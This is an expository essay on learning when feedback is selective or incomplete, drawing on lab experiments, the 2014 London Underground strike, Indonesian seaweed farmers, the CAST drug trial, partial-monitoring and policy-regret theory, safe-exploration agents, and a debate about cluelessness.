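In the experiments described so far, people lacked the observations they needed. In *Endogenous Sample Selection*, Esponda and Vespa (2018) asked whether people draw the right conclusions when they have the observations but a selective process produced them.

In an invented example of the difficulty, Ann and two colleagues vote on projects by majority, and half of all proposed projects are good. Her colleagues have some inside knowledge, and each approves a good project 90 per cent of the time and a bad one 50 per cent of the time, independently of the other. Ann knows nothing about the projects except how earlier ones turned out, and the committee learns this only for projects that go ahead.

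| Projects | Share that are good |
|---|---|
| All proposals | 50% |
| Those that go ahead if Ann always votes yes | 57% |
| Those that go ahead if Ann always votes no | 76% |
| Those on which her colleagues disagree | 26% |

Suppose Ann has been voting no. She sees that 76 per cent of the projects that went ahead were good, and concludes that she should start voting yes. But those projects went ahead because both colleagues approved them. Her vote matters only when her colleagues disagree, and 26 per cent of the projects they disagree on are good. If a good project gains as much as a bad one loses, she should keep voting no.

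She could learn this from a year of voting yes, if she kept a record of her colleagues' votes and looked only at the projects that divided them. Esponda and Vespa gave their participants enough data to correct for the selection if they understood it. Almost none made the best use of that data. They followed simple rules of thumb instead, and their choices settled into a stable pattern.

This finding is less hopeful than those on full feedback. Beekeepers mostly found the right rule when they saw every outcome, so their errors otherwise came from missing data. Esponda and Vespa's participants had enough data but misread it. An agent that does the same could explore as much as any theorem requires and still hold a false belief, because the theorems assume that it interprets its observations correctly.

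### Learning what game one is playing

In a game, the missing information may be about the other player. Oechssler and Schipper (2003), in *Can You Guess the Game You Are Playing?*, had pairs of participants play a simple game repeatedly. Each participant knew only her own payoffs and had to infer her opponent's from how he played, and many guessed wrong.

A player learns little about her opponent's payoffs from his moves once play has settled down. If he answers the same move in the same way every round, she learns that he prefers this answer to his alternatives, but not by how much. Two players can therefore reach a stable pattern, even a Nash equilibrium, without knowing which game they are playing.

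In *Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment*, Fudenberg and Vespa (2019) tested a more specific prediction of the theory of self-confirming equilibrium. In their game, a player can stay out or go in, and sees how her opponent responds only if she goes in. There are two types of player, with different payoffs. Suppose one type has good reason to go in, and the other stays out because she expects a hostile response.

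Fudenberg and Vespa compared keeping participants' types fixed throughout with having the computer reassign them each round. When types are fixed, those who stay out never see a response, so they can go on expecting a hostile one. When types are reassigned, everyone is sometimes the type that goes in, so they see the responses and can use what they learned when they are next the other type. The theory therefore allows more false beliefs to last when types are fixed, and the differences in play fitted this prediction.

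Their result suggests a remedy that doesn't require anyone to choose an option that looks bad. An organization can rotate people between roles, giving each of them experience that would require too great a sacrifice to seek in a single role. This works only if what people learn in one role also holds in another, as it did in the experiment.

### Participants who already know the options

In many of these experiments, avoidance let false beliefs persist, but the participants were seldom unaware in the strict sense, because the instructions had usually told them what they could do and what might happen.

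Fazio and colleagues mentioned both shape and speckles in the instructions for the real experiment because some people in pilot tests had trouble noticing how the beans differed in the time available. Those pilot players may have been closer to the farmer's situation than anyone in the published results. Liu and colleagues went further and let people start only after they had passed a quiz on the three features and on what happens when they avoid a bee. A participant who then ignored the legs had thought of them, at least at the beginning, and later stopped attending to them. This is closer to being unaware that a variable is relevant, which Halpern and colleagues count as a kind of unawareness, than to never having thought of the variable.

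Asking people afterwards doesn't settle whether they had noticed a feature during the task. Rich and Gureckis asked which features had been useful by listing all four with a box beside each, so a participant who had never noticed the bees' antennae would notice them on reading the list.

A direct test would have to leave something out of the instructions, such as a useful move, and count how many people find it and after how many attempts. These counts could also be used to estimate the discovery probability, which Halpern, Rong and Saxena's agent has to know in advance. Becker and colleagues' experiments on unforeseen events come closer to such a test, but they examine how people revise their beliefs after a surprise, not whether they would have looked for one.

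Full feedback, the remedy that worked best in these experiments, also relies on an experimenter who knows what would have happened. The equivalent for the farmer would be a yearly letter with the yield his field would have produced unsprayed. He would learn that this yield was 10 tonnes, but he would still not learn about the bees.

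## Field evidence: what forced and random departures from habit revealed

A farmer who always sprays never sees the harvest he would have had without spraying. But sometimes an event outside his control, such as a broken sprayer, stops him. If he doesn't go back to spraying once he can, he has probably found something he likes better. A researcher who knows whose habits the event interrupted and whose it didn't can compare the two groups to estimate how many people were missing a better option.

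The interruption must be unrelated to the agent's own reasons for changing course. Suppose the farmer skips the spray only in droughts, when the crop is hardly worth protecting, and a drought reduces his harvest by 5 tonnes. His unsprayed field then yields 5 tonnes instead of 10. He compares this with his usual 8 and concludes that the spray adds 3 tonnes, when it takes away 2. If his sprayer breaks down in an ordinary year, he harvests 10 and can see the loss. A breakdown could also happen in a drought, but across many farms breakdowns are no more common in droughts than in other years, so comparing farms in the same years isn't misleading on average.

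The error in the first case is *selection bias*, which arises when the cases where people take an option already differ from those where they don't. As *An Introduction to the “Handbook of Field Experiments”* explains, researchers can eliminate it by controlling who gets which treatment, for instance by drawing lots. When they can't draw lots, they have to look for an event that assigns treatments almost at random.

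### Two days without the usual route

London Underground staff went on strike on 5 and 6 February 2014. The strike closed 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of that time, and all were open again on the morning of the 7th. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) used the strike to test whether commuters had been taking their best route to work.

In the 2015 working paper of the same title, Larcom and colleagues used numbered fare cards to track 18,113 commuters. Each had travelled in the morning rush hour on every working day outside the strike and on at least one strike day. (The published version may give different figures, since Ormerod (2017), in *Mind the gap*, a newspaper column about it, mentions nearly 100,000 commuters.) The researchers defined each person's usual journey as the pair of stations they used most before the strike. They then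 compared how much commuters disrupted by the strike departed from their usual journeys with how much the others did.

It was hard to tell who had been disrupted, because the cards show where a passenger enters and leaves the network but not where she changes trains. Larcom and colleagues therefore tried several definitions of disruption. The table covers 6,946 people who had made the same journey every morning before the strike. It shows the difference between disrupted and other commuters in the share making a different journey on 14 February, the last working day in the data.

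| Who counts as disrupted | Extra share who had switched |
|---|---|
| Anyone who made a different journey during the strike | 5.4 percentage points |
| Anyone whose usual first or last station closed | 2.6 points |
| Anyone whose travel time changed by at least 20 per cent | 1.2 points |
| Anyone whose travel time changed by a factor of two | 2.8 points |

The researchers prefer the first figure because the other definitions put some disrupted people in the comparison group, such as those who had to change at a closed station, which makes the difference look smaller. They also point out that under those definitions the comparison group became 4 to 5 points less likely to make its usual journey after the strike, although nothing should have changed for people the strike didn't affect. But any group should show some decline, because the researchers chose each person's usual journey to fit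 the weeks before the strike.

The first definition also depends partly on commuters' own decisions. Someone who started a new job on 5 February would count as disrupted and would never go back, as would someone who had been about to try another route anyway. Station closures don't depend on passengers' plans, so the second figure is less affected by this problem, though it is probably too low. A cautious estimate is that between one in forty and one in twenty of these very regular commuters switched because of the strike.

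These commuters may have learned something rather than just formed a new habit. Two days is a short time for a habit to form, and some of the individual records look like deliberate comparison. One commuter, who had always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf, started from Elverson Road during the strike, then alternated between the two stations for a while and settled on Elverson Road.

Commuters also seem to have lacked information about the alternatives. The Underground map is a diagram, and distances on it correlate only weakly with true distances (0.22). In a little over half of the researchers' tests, disrupted commuters were less likely to return to their old journey if the map was more distorted around their station. Those who had been using slow lines were also more likely to switch.

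People may fail to return to a habit for reasons other than learning. Ketter, Morris and Yu (2025), in *A new equilibrium*, found that COVID-19 lockdowns still affected working from home after the restrictions ended. But firms had meanwhile adopted new technology and changed how they hired and used their offices, and workers' commuting distances had changed. Someone who had learned nothing about the merits of working from home might still have had no office to return to. The strike is better evidence of learning because the old route was available again, unchanged, after two days.

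### What the strike cost and what it gained

Disrupted commuters lost an average of 4.5 minutes per journey during the strike. Afterwards, their journey times fell by about 1 per cent relative to everyone else's, which is about 20 seconds on a typical 32-minute trip, or 40 seconds a day. This average includes those who went back to their old route.

To compare the time saved with the time lost, Larcom and colleagues assume that 5 per cent of disrupted commuters found a better route and will use it for four years. They calculate that the strike saved time overall if each of these people gained at least 37 seconds a day. Since the average gain was 40 seconds even with everyone else included, they conclude that the strike produced a net saving for London.

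If all the savings went to one commuter in twenty, each would have to save nearly seven minutes on a 32-minute journey, which is possible but seems a lot. Some people may have saved time without counting as switchers, because they found a better place to change trains but kept the same first and last stations. The four years are also an assumption, since the data end six working days after the strike. Some of the switchers might have found their new route within a year or two anyway.

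Larcom and colleagues also ask whether commuters had been right not to look for a better route. They put a monetary value on commuting time and estimate that not looking would have been right only if trying the best untried route for one day cost a commuter more than £380. They find so high a cost implausible and conclude that people explore too little.

The calculation assumes that commuters expected the gains the researchers later measured. But a commuter who was sure her route was the best would have seen no value in trying another, and would have refused even if a trial cost much less than £380. Larcom and colleagues acknowledge that commuters' beliefs may have been too pessimistic. We therefore can't tell from the £380 whether people undervalue exploration in general or just underrate the routes they haven't tried. The published abstract says that search costs "alone" are unlikely to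 explain the behaviour, a weaker claim than the working paper's.

### Farmers who already had the evidence

The commuters had little experience of other routes, but seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia had years of relevant experience and still missed what they could have learned from it. They cut seaweed into pieces called pods, tie the pods to lines in shallow water, and harvest them after 35 to 40 days. In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) surveyed 489 of these farmers, who had grown seaweed for 18 years on average. Nearly all could say how far apart they set their lines, but 86 per cent could not say how big their pods were, and 87 per cent would not even guess what size would be best.

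These farmers paid no attention to pod size, so they cut pods of many different sizes for the same plot and unknowingly ran an experiment every season. Unlike the farmer with the spray, who has no unsprayed harvests to learn from, they had the harvests but no record of which pods had produced them.

Hanna and colleagues explain this with a model in which a farmer decides which parts of his work to track. Tracking takes effort, so he tracks only what he thinks is likely enough to matter. Suppose he sees a 2 per cent chance that pod size matters, and thinks that if it does, getting it right would raise his income by 20 per cent. He then expects to gain 0.4 per cent by tracking it, and if that doesn't justify the effort, he won't bother. He therefore never sees the evidence that would change his mind, and he keeps ignoring pod size. Hanna and colleagues prove that he can lose any amount in this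 way, however little effort tracking would take.

Drawing lots to decide the size of each pod would not help such a farmer, because his pods already vary at random. The convergence theorems assume that an agent who tries an option records what happened, but Hanna and colleagues' farmer can learn from the variation only if he notices it.

The researchers tested this on the plots of 117 of the farmers, chosen at random. For 65 farmers, they sorted the pods each had cut as usual into small, medium and large, and planted each group on separate lines. For the other 52, they tried a wider range of sizes.

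| Change in pod size | Estimated gain in income for the median farmer |
|---|---|
| From his average size to the best of the sizes he already cut | 7% |
| From the worst to the best of the sizes he already cut | 23% |
| From his average size to the best of the wider range | 38% |

These are projections from the trial plots that assume constant prices, and nobody measured the farmers' later income. The first two rows show gains that farmers could have found in their own harvests. The third suggests that they had also explored too little, since some would have done better with sizes they never cut. By contrast, nearly all of them had an opinion about the distance between pods, and the distance they used was already about right. The researchers compared spacings of 15 and 20 centimetres, and 15 was better for 80 per cent of farmers, most of whom were already using it.

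The farmers saw or helped with the planting, weighing and harvesting, so they had access to all the results. Afterwards, their pod sizes did not change significantly compared with those of farmers outside the trial. The researchers then gave each farmer a table of the results from his own plot, with the most profitable size highlighted, and talked him through it. About two months later, the trial farmers had increased their pod size by about 7 grams relative to the other farmers, whose pods averaged 95 grams.

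The 7-gram effect is small and was significant only at the 10 per cent level, or not even that when the researchers allowed for fixed differences between farmers. The contrast between the two follow-up visits is statistically stronger. But every farmer in the trial eventually received a summary table, so there was no randomly chosen group that had the trial without the summary, and a delayed reaction to the trial itself would look much the same as an effect of the summary.

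The table highlighted the best size, so it was also a recommendation, and the farmers may simply have followed it. The survey gives some reason to doubt this. Only about 10 per cent of farmers said they would change their methods on the advice of a friend, a charity or the government, while about 40 per cent said they would after seeing results from other plots.

### A treatment that improved the sign doctors watched

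After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that doctors often treated these beats with drugs that suppress them. A doctor could confirm from a recording of the heartbeat that the drug was suppressing the extra beats, but could not observe whether the same patient would have lived longer without it.

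In 1982, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a pilot study to see whether such drugs could safely reduce the extra beats. Its 500 patients were too few to show any effect on deaths, according to the registry entry that Veeva reproduces. The institute designed the larger Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, to measure that effect. As 2 Minute Medicine describes, researchers first gave patients the drugs openly to find those for whom a drug reduced the extra beats by 80 to 90 per cent. They then randomly assigned these patients to receive that drug or a placebo.

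The researchers stopped testing two of the trial's drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients on them were dying. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count after an average of ten months.

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths | 63 | 26 |
| Share who died | 8.3% | 3.5% |

That is about one additional death for every 21 patients treated. Pratt and Moyé, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, recall that the trial was designed to test whether suppressing the extra beats would reduce deaths from abnormal heart rhythms. In the preliminary results, these deaths were instead 3.6 times as common on the two drugs as on the placebo.

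A doctor could hardly have discovered this from his own patients. If 20 of them took one of these drugs, he would expect one or two deaths in ten months, compared with fewer than one without it. Even on the drug, there is about a one-in-six chance that none of them would die. If a patient did die, the earlier heart attack would seem enough to explain it. Other symptoms would not have warned him either, since fainting and further non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups. Like the French doctors in Panama, he would have nothing to compare the deaths with.

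The feedback a prescribing doctor got was encouraging, because the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats in the same patients whose risk of death they raised. A randomized trial that counted only extra heartbeats would have made the drugs look successful. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) revealed the harm because it assigned patients randomly and counted deaths.

The trial showed that the drugs had killed people, but Echt and colleagues could not say how. The results for encainide and flecainide also didn't settle whether other drugs would do the same, so the researchers then tested a third, moricizine, in CAST-II. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a report on both trials, they stopped CAST-II early too, because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug and there was little chance of a long-term benefit.

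### Building departures into the rule

An agent can also plan its own departures from habit. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, treat screening job applicants as a bandit problem in which the firm sees each applicant's CV but learns how good applicants are only by interviewing them. An algorithm trained on past interviews therefore favours people who resemble earlier successes and gets no new evidence about the kinds of people it rejects.

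The researchers used recruiting records from a Fortune 500 company that rejects about 95 per cent of applicants based on their CVs. According to MIT Sloan, only 10 per cent of those it interviews get an offer. The researchers compared three algorithms. The first was trained once on past data. The second kept adding the results of the applicants it had selected to its data. The third added a bonus to the scores of applicants whose quality was uncertain.

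In a simplified example, a firm has interviewed 1,000 people from familiar universities and hired 100, and has interviewed 20 from unfamiliar universities and hired one. The estimated success rates are 10 and 5 per cent, so an algorithm that uses only these estimates will never choose the unfamiliar group again. Suppose the algorithm instead adds a bonus of twice the estimate's standard error, which measures how far off the estimate is likely to be. The familiar group then scores 11.9 per cent and the unfamiliar group 14.7, so the firm interviews more people from unfamiliar universities. If it has hired 10 out of 200 of them after those interviews, their score falls to 8.1 per cent and the firm stops interviewing them. If it has hired 30, it has found good applicants whom the first algorithm would have missed.

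The second algorithm also updates, but only on people it already rated highly, so one unlucky batch of interviews can lead it to stop selecting applicants from a whole group, as in the hot stove effect. Li and colleagues report that the exploring algorithm improved the quality of applicants selected for interview, as measured by eventual hiring rates, and made the selection more diverse.

This evidence is weaker than a trial's because the researchers ran the algorithms on past records, and no recruiter interviewed the people the algorithms would have added. The researchers had to estimate how those people would have done in interviews. Hiring rates also measure what the company thought of applicants, not how well they later did the job, so if its interviewers undervalue some group, more interviews will not correct their judgment.

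The bonus also applies only to uncertainty the algorithm can represent. It can draw attention to a university with few past applicants, but not to a talent that doesn't appear in the application.

### Unaware, or only undecided?

Travel-card data show which commuters switched routes, but not whether they learned of a new option. One commuter may have discovered during the strike that a second station was within walking distance of her office, while another had known about it for years but never tried it. Larcom and colleagues quote a newspaper article in which one of the writers had realized only the week before that Goodge Street is a short walk from Euston. That is closer to a discovery than a change of mind, but nobody knows how many switchers were like that writer.

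Hanna and colleagues, who could question their farmers, describe them as knowing that pods have a size but not appreciating that it matters. They compare the farmers to the doctors who dismissed hand-washing long after someone had suggested that it might prevent deaths in childbirth. Their survey also suggests that mentioning a neglected variable may do little to help. The researchers asked the farmers about pod size and measured pods on their plots, but even those who then took part in the trial made no significant change until they saw the summary.

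The CAST researchers had also considered the danger but underestimated it. They kept a count of heart rhythm disturbances that the drugs might have caused.

It is also hard to say how often a break in habit reveals nothing. The strike led roughly 5 per cent of the disrupted commuters to switch routes. Some of the rest must have confirmed that their old route was best. Others may have tried a better route on a wet morning when it was unusually crowded, and decided never to use it again.

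Larcom and colleagues argue that constraints can benefit people by making them experiment. They cite the British, who took to port when a conflict with France cut off their supply of French wine, and Dick Fosbury, who invented a new way of high-jumping because he wasn't good enough at the old one. Both experiments succeeded, but people forget the shortages that only deprived them of something, and any estimate of the benefit of constraints should count those too. If one disrupted commuter in a hundred had found a better route, instead of one in twenty, each person who found one would have needed to save about three minutes a day to make up for the time everyone lost.

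Even a complete count of people who returned to their habits would include both those whose habits had been right and those who had abandoned the alternative too soon. If a farmer's sprayer broke down for one season but his pollinators needed three years without spraying to recover, he would see no reason to stop spraying and would repair it. A researcher studying the breakdown would record him as having already found his best option.

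## Consequences that no trial reveals: theory and a current dispute

If the farmer's sprayer stayed broken for four years, he would see a 10-tonne harvest. But he only weighs the crop, so even if he never repaired the sprayer, he wouldn't find out whether his spray had been getting into the neighbour's well. Some consequences stay hidden however many options an agent tries, and others appear only in a trial that does lasting harm.

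### When feedback can't tell the options apart

Suppose a better-informed farmer knows that spray can seep into the well, but doesn't know whether the ground under his field is leaky or sound.

| | Loss on leaky ground | Loss on sound ground | What he sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray | 1 | 0 | the usual sprayed crop |
| Leave the field unsprayed | 0 | 1 | the usual unsprayed crop |

The crop weighs the same on either kind of ground, so he can't learn which kind he has by trying either option. If he sprays with probability *q* each year, he loses an average of *q* a year on leaky ground and 1 − *q* on sound ground, and at least one of these losses is a half or more. He could draw lots for a thousand years, trying both options hundreds of times, and know no more about his ground than he did at the start.

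Computer scientists call problems of this kind *partial monitoring*. Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Partial monitoring*, classify those with finitely many actions and outcomes by how fast the learner's worst-case regret grows over *T* rounds under the best possible method. Regret here is measured against taking the best single action throughout. Apart from some special cases, it grows at one of only four rates.

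| Class | Growth of regret over *T* rounds | Rounds until average regret is about 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | none | none |
| Easy | √*T* | 10,000 |
| Hard | *T*^(2/3) | 1,000,000 |
| Hopeless | *T* | never |

The last column ignores constant factors, which differ between problems.

In a trivial problem, one action is best whatever happens. Bandit problems count as easy, because the learner finds out about an option by using it. In a hard problem, she has to take a high-loss action just for the information. If she does so *k* times, she loses about *k*, and then about 1/√*k* in each later round because of her remaining uncertainty. Her total loss over *T* rounds, about *k* + *T*/√*k*, is smallest when *k* is roughly *T*^(2/3). In a hopeless problem, no combination of actions produces the feedback she would need.

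The farmer's problem would no longer be hopeless if he could leave the field fallow for a year and have the ground tested, at a loss of *c* on either kind of ground. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) analyzes a spam filter with the same structure, which can guess "spam" or "not spam", or answer "don't know" and find out which it was. The problem is hard if *c* is above a half, easy if *c* is a half or less, and trivial if *c* is zero. The dividing line is a half because a guess at even odds loses a half on average. If *c* is less than that, testing is sometimes the best choice even without counting what the farmer learns.

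Lattimore and Szepesvári also completed the classification by including problems with actions that can tie for best but are never the only best choice. Such an action may still supply information that makes a hopeless problem hard, or a hard one easy. A problem's class therefore depends on which actions are on the list. The theory assumes that the learner knows every action, loss and signal, but a farmer may never have thought of testing the ground, and the problem is then hopeless until someone suggests it.

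A problem can also be hopeless even when the learner can identify most outcomes. An example from Bartók and colleagues has two actions and six possible outcomes. The learner can identify the first four outcomes exactly but can't distinguish the fifth from the sixth. Across the six outcomes, in order, one action's losses are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the other's are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

Suppose the first outcome occurs 45 per cent of the time, and she gets the ambiguous signal the other 55 per cent. If that signal always means the fifth outcome, the first action is better by 0.6 a round on average. If it always means the sixth, the second action is better by 0.5. Her records would look the same in both cases, so more rounds wouldn't help her decide.

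### Effects that a short trial misses

Regret can also be misleading when effects are slow. Suppose again that the pollinators need three unsprayed years to recover, and that the farmer harvests 4 tonnes a year until then and 10 afterwards. The farmer has sprayed for thirty years and harvested 240 tonnes in total.

The standard calculation of regret takes his history as given and changes only the current year's choice. In any one of those years, leaving the field unsprayed would have given him 4 tonnes instead of 8, so by this measure he has no regret. But if he had left the field unsprayed for all thirty years, he would have harvested 12 tonnes in the first three years and 270 in the rest, 42 more in total than he got.

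Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, call this second comparison *policy regret*. Let *f*ₜ be the harvest in year *t*, which may depend on every choice so far. Let *x*₁, *x*₂, … be the choices he made and *y* the best constant alternative. In terms of harvests (they use losses), the two measures are

regret = Σ *f*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁, *y*) − Σ *f*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ)

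policy regret = Σ *f*ₜ(*y*, …, *y*) − Σ *f*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ)

Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can keep its standard regret low by repeating an action that makes every option bad in the next round. The algorithm loses heavily, but it would have lost heavily by switching to any other action too. The farmer's habit is similar, since an unsprayed year looks bad only because he sprayed in the years before it.

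Their remedy is to keep to one option for a whole batch of rounds and judge it by its average over the batch.

| Length of the unsprayed trial | Average harvest | Compared with 8 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4 tonnes | worse |
| 4 years | 5.5 tonnes | worse |
| 9 years | 8 tonnes | equal |
| 20 years | 9.1 tonnes | better |

If the farmer knows the field's memory is three years long, he can ignore the first three harvests of each batch, so a four-year trial is enough. If he doesn't know this, he needs a much longer trial to reach the same conclusion.

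Arora and colleagues prove that if choices stop affecting outcomes after some fixed number of rounds, the method's policy regret grows no faster than *T*^(2/3) when there are finitely many options. The algorithm can be run without knowing that number of rounds, but its batches lengthen only slowly as the horizon grows. With two options, a farmer would have to plan about 9,700 years ahead for the batches to reach ten years. They lengthen this slowly because the guarantee has to cover the worst case, and a farmer who suspected a slow effect could choose longer batches.

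If a choice can affect losses in every later round, no method can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than *T*. Suppose a learner has two options, and the one she is more likely to take first will ruin every later round, whatever she does afterwards. The other option causes no loss. She can't tell which is which before choosing, so her expected loss is at least half of what the bad option causes. Her standard regret is still zero, because after the wrong choice all her options are equally bad.

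### When trying everything is fatal

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) ask what happens to an agent that never stops exploring in a world where some harm is permanent. They call an agent *asymptotically optimal* if, in any environment a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as possible from whatever situation it is in. This requirement seems modest, since an agent stuck in a trap meets it by doing the best it can there.

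They prove that such an agent will, with probability one, either destroy itself or reach a point where it no longer has any real opportunity to do so. They call the latter outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that can't reach anything dangerous can't do very much. (They compare this with mental hospitals, which know that even a pen gives a patient the capacity for self-destruction.)

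The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it has tried something nine times without benefit and decides never to try it again. In another possible environment, everything looks the same so far, but a tenth attempt would bring the highest reward forever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it must make the tenth attempt and, by the same argument, the eleventh.

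Now suppose that one of the actions the learner keeps trying has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying it each time. The learner has about a 50% chance of surviving 693 attempts, and its chance of survival approaches zero as the attempts continue. Endless exploration makes destruction certain here for the same reason that it makes discovery certain in the convergence theorems.

Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment never lets an agent keep getting close to the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found such a reward could safely stop exploring. Their conclusion also depends on requiring the agent to succeed in every computable environment, even absurd ones. An asymptotically optimal agent would therefore keep testing whether it could fly by jumping from high enough. One of the three authors wondered about this as a child. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he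 might be missing out on a great deal.

In this light, a Bayesian agent that stops exploring looks wiser. Cohen and colleagues point out that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical Bayesian agent, may at some point decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, and they consider this reasonable. AIXI may miss a reward by stopping, but it may also avoid an action that would have destroyed it.

An agent can reduce the danger by letting someone else explore. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called Mentee, which sometimes hands its next choice to a mentor and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over a choice falls to zero. They tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a one-in-five chance of holding a trap that deducted 30 points at every step from then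 on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over about 7 per cent of its choices and, on average over 20 runs, scored higher than its mentor and higher than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

This makes exploration as safe as the mentor, but Mentee can still walk into a trap when it acts on its own beliefs, and it may never discover good options that its mentor never takes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives a stronger guarantee under stronger assumptions, including that the agent can apply what it learns to similar situations. The agent's average regret then falls to zero, even though some mistakes are irreversible, and it asks for help on a shrinking share of steps.

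Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, considers an agent that has no mentor but can abstain instead of acting. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while acting gives a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit. Plaut proves that caution in unfamiliar situations can work when those situations come independently from a fixed distribution. But if every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting is better than abstaining, and its regret grows in proportion to time.

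These methods require the agent to recognize what is unfamiliar, and Plaut's agent must also know of a safe option. The farmer would probably choose spraying as his safe option, since he has done it for decades without noticing any harm.

### Consequences that nobody will observe

An *impartial altruist* wants to do what is best for everyone her actions affect, however distant in space or time. She will never observe most of those effects. In a 2025 series of essays, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that unawareness therefore leaves her with no impartial grounds for preferring any act to any other. He uses "unawareness" more broadly than Schipper does, to include possibilities that a person has only vaguely in mind.

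DiGiovanni says that someone *c-prefers* one action to another if she prefers it because of an impartial comparison of their possible consequences. His argument, which he condenses in *Cluelessness*, has three premises:

- To justify c-preferring A to B, she must in some sense expect that an idealized version of herself, who could add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
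- If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no argument for expecting A's value to be higher than B's, lower or equal. The values are then incomparable, and she shouldn't force herself to make a best guess.
- Because of unawareness, our understanding of the consequences of any two actions is that coarse.

He concludes that we aren't justified in c-preferring any action to any other.

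Incomparable options differ from equally good ones in how a small improvement affects the choice between them. Suppose a donor is deciding whether to fund a clinic, counting its effects on population, politics and technology for centuries to come. Across her credal set, the difference in value between funding it and not funding it ranges from −1,000 to +1,500. If the two options were equally good, a small extra benefit would make funding the clinic the better choice. But if she learns that the clinic will do 10 more units of good than she thought, the range becomes −990 to +1,510, which still includes both negative and positive values, so she still doesn't know what to do.

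DiGiovanni argues that weighty considerations lie on both sides and that any precise way of balancing them would be arbitrary. He does not claim that the effects we overlook are probably bad, or that the mere possibility of overlooking something defeats a preference. He also doesn't extend the conclusion to everyday decisions such as treating a headache, where our understanding is much less coarse. The difference is one of degree, so his argument depends heavily on the third premise, which he calls empirical.

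### Simulated agents that act or abstain

The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, invited essays criticizing this argument and set aside a week in August 2026 to discuss them (EA Forum, *Cluelessness Critiques Week*). In one entry, *The Learning Trap*, posted on 3 July, dan.pandori (2026) objects that acting is how people first become aware of things.

According to a note at the end, Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the entire essay, including the argument, simulations and code. The person who posted it chose this line of criticism from several the model proposed, reproduced the results and endorses the argument.

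*The Learning Trap* presents three models. In the first, an agent chooses 500 times among ten interventions and a safe option worth zero. The interventions' true values come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, so about half are harmful. After each choice, the agent gets a noisy reading of the value of the intervention it took.

| Agent | How it chooses | Average total value |
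|---|---|---|
| Precise Bayesian | draws a value for each intervention from its beliefs and takes the highest if it is above zero | about 661 |
| Free-picker | has a credal set and picks at random among the options it can't rule out | about 670 |
| Defaulter | has the same credal set, but acts only if an intervention's worst-case estimate is above zero | 0 |
| Random chooser | picks any intervention at random | near 0 |

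The difference between 661 and 670 is not meaningful, because which agent ranks higher changes with the random numbers used. An agent that knew the best intervention from the start would average about 770.

The free-picker learns quickly because trying an intervention narrows its range of estimates. Before any trial, its credal set puts the average value of each intervention between −1.5 and +1.5. At the simulation's noise level, eight trials reduce the width of this range from 3 to 1, and twenty reduce it to 0.5. The agent rules out an intervention once another's worst-case estimate is higher than its best case. It begins with eleven options it can't rule out and ends with one.

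The defaulter never acted in 300 runs. Its rule guarantees this, so one run would have been enough to show it. Every worst-case estimate starts at −1.5, so the agent takes the safe option and the estimates never change. The agent is in the same position as the farmer who judges an unsprayed field by its worst possible yield.

The free-picker's success is more informative, but the model makes learning easy. Each reading measures everything the intervention does, without bias. A typical harmful intervention loses about 0.8 per step, and the agent can drop it at any time. The problem is easy in Bartók and colleagues' terms, and it contains none of the traps that destroy Cohen and colleagues' agents.

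The second model removes the feedback. An agent chooses once between two actions whose values are equal and opposite, and its evidence favours neither. Over 200,000 draws, acting on a best guess and flipping a coin each averaged 0.001, with a standard error of 0.002. The guess had no connection with the truth, so it could not do better than chance. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about isolated decisions of this kind. Like the farmer's choice about the well, they are hopeless problems in which no record of past choices would help.

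The third model is the essay's main argument against him. An agent can stay in a familiar domain and get 1 a step, or enter an unfamiliar one. With probability *p*, the unfamiliar domain is good and pays 2 a step. Otherwise, entering does harm *c* once, after which the agent goes home. A single visit shows which kind of domain it is. Over *T* steps, an agent that explores gains *T* if the domain is good, compared with staying at home. If it is bad, the agent loses *c* and also the 1 it would have earned during the visit. Exploring is therefore better if

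*pT* > (1 − *p*)(*c* + 1), or *p* > (*c* + 1) / (*T* + *c* + 1)

When *c* is 50, the agent needs *p* to be above 0.84 with 10 steps, 0.34 with 100 steps, and 0.09 with 500 steps.

Now suppose the agent can say only that *p* is between 0.15 and 0.9. With 500 steps, exploring is better even at 0.15, so it is better at every probability in the agent's credal set, and the agent doesn't have to settle on a precise one. The essay concludes that two acts may be incomparable even when a policy of exploring and then adapting is clearly better than a policy of never getting involved.

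### DiGiovanni's replies

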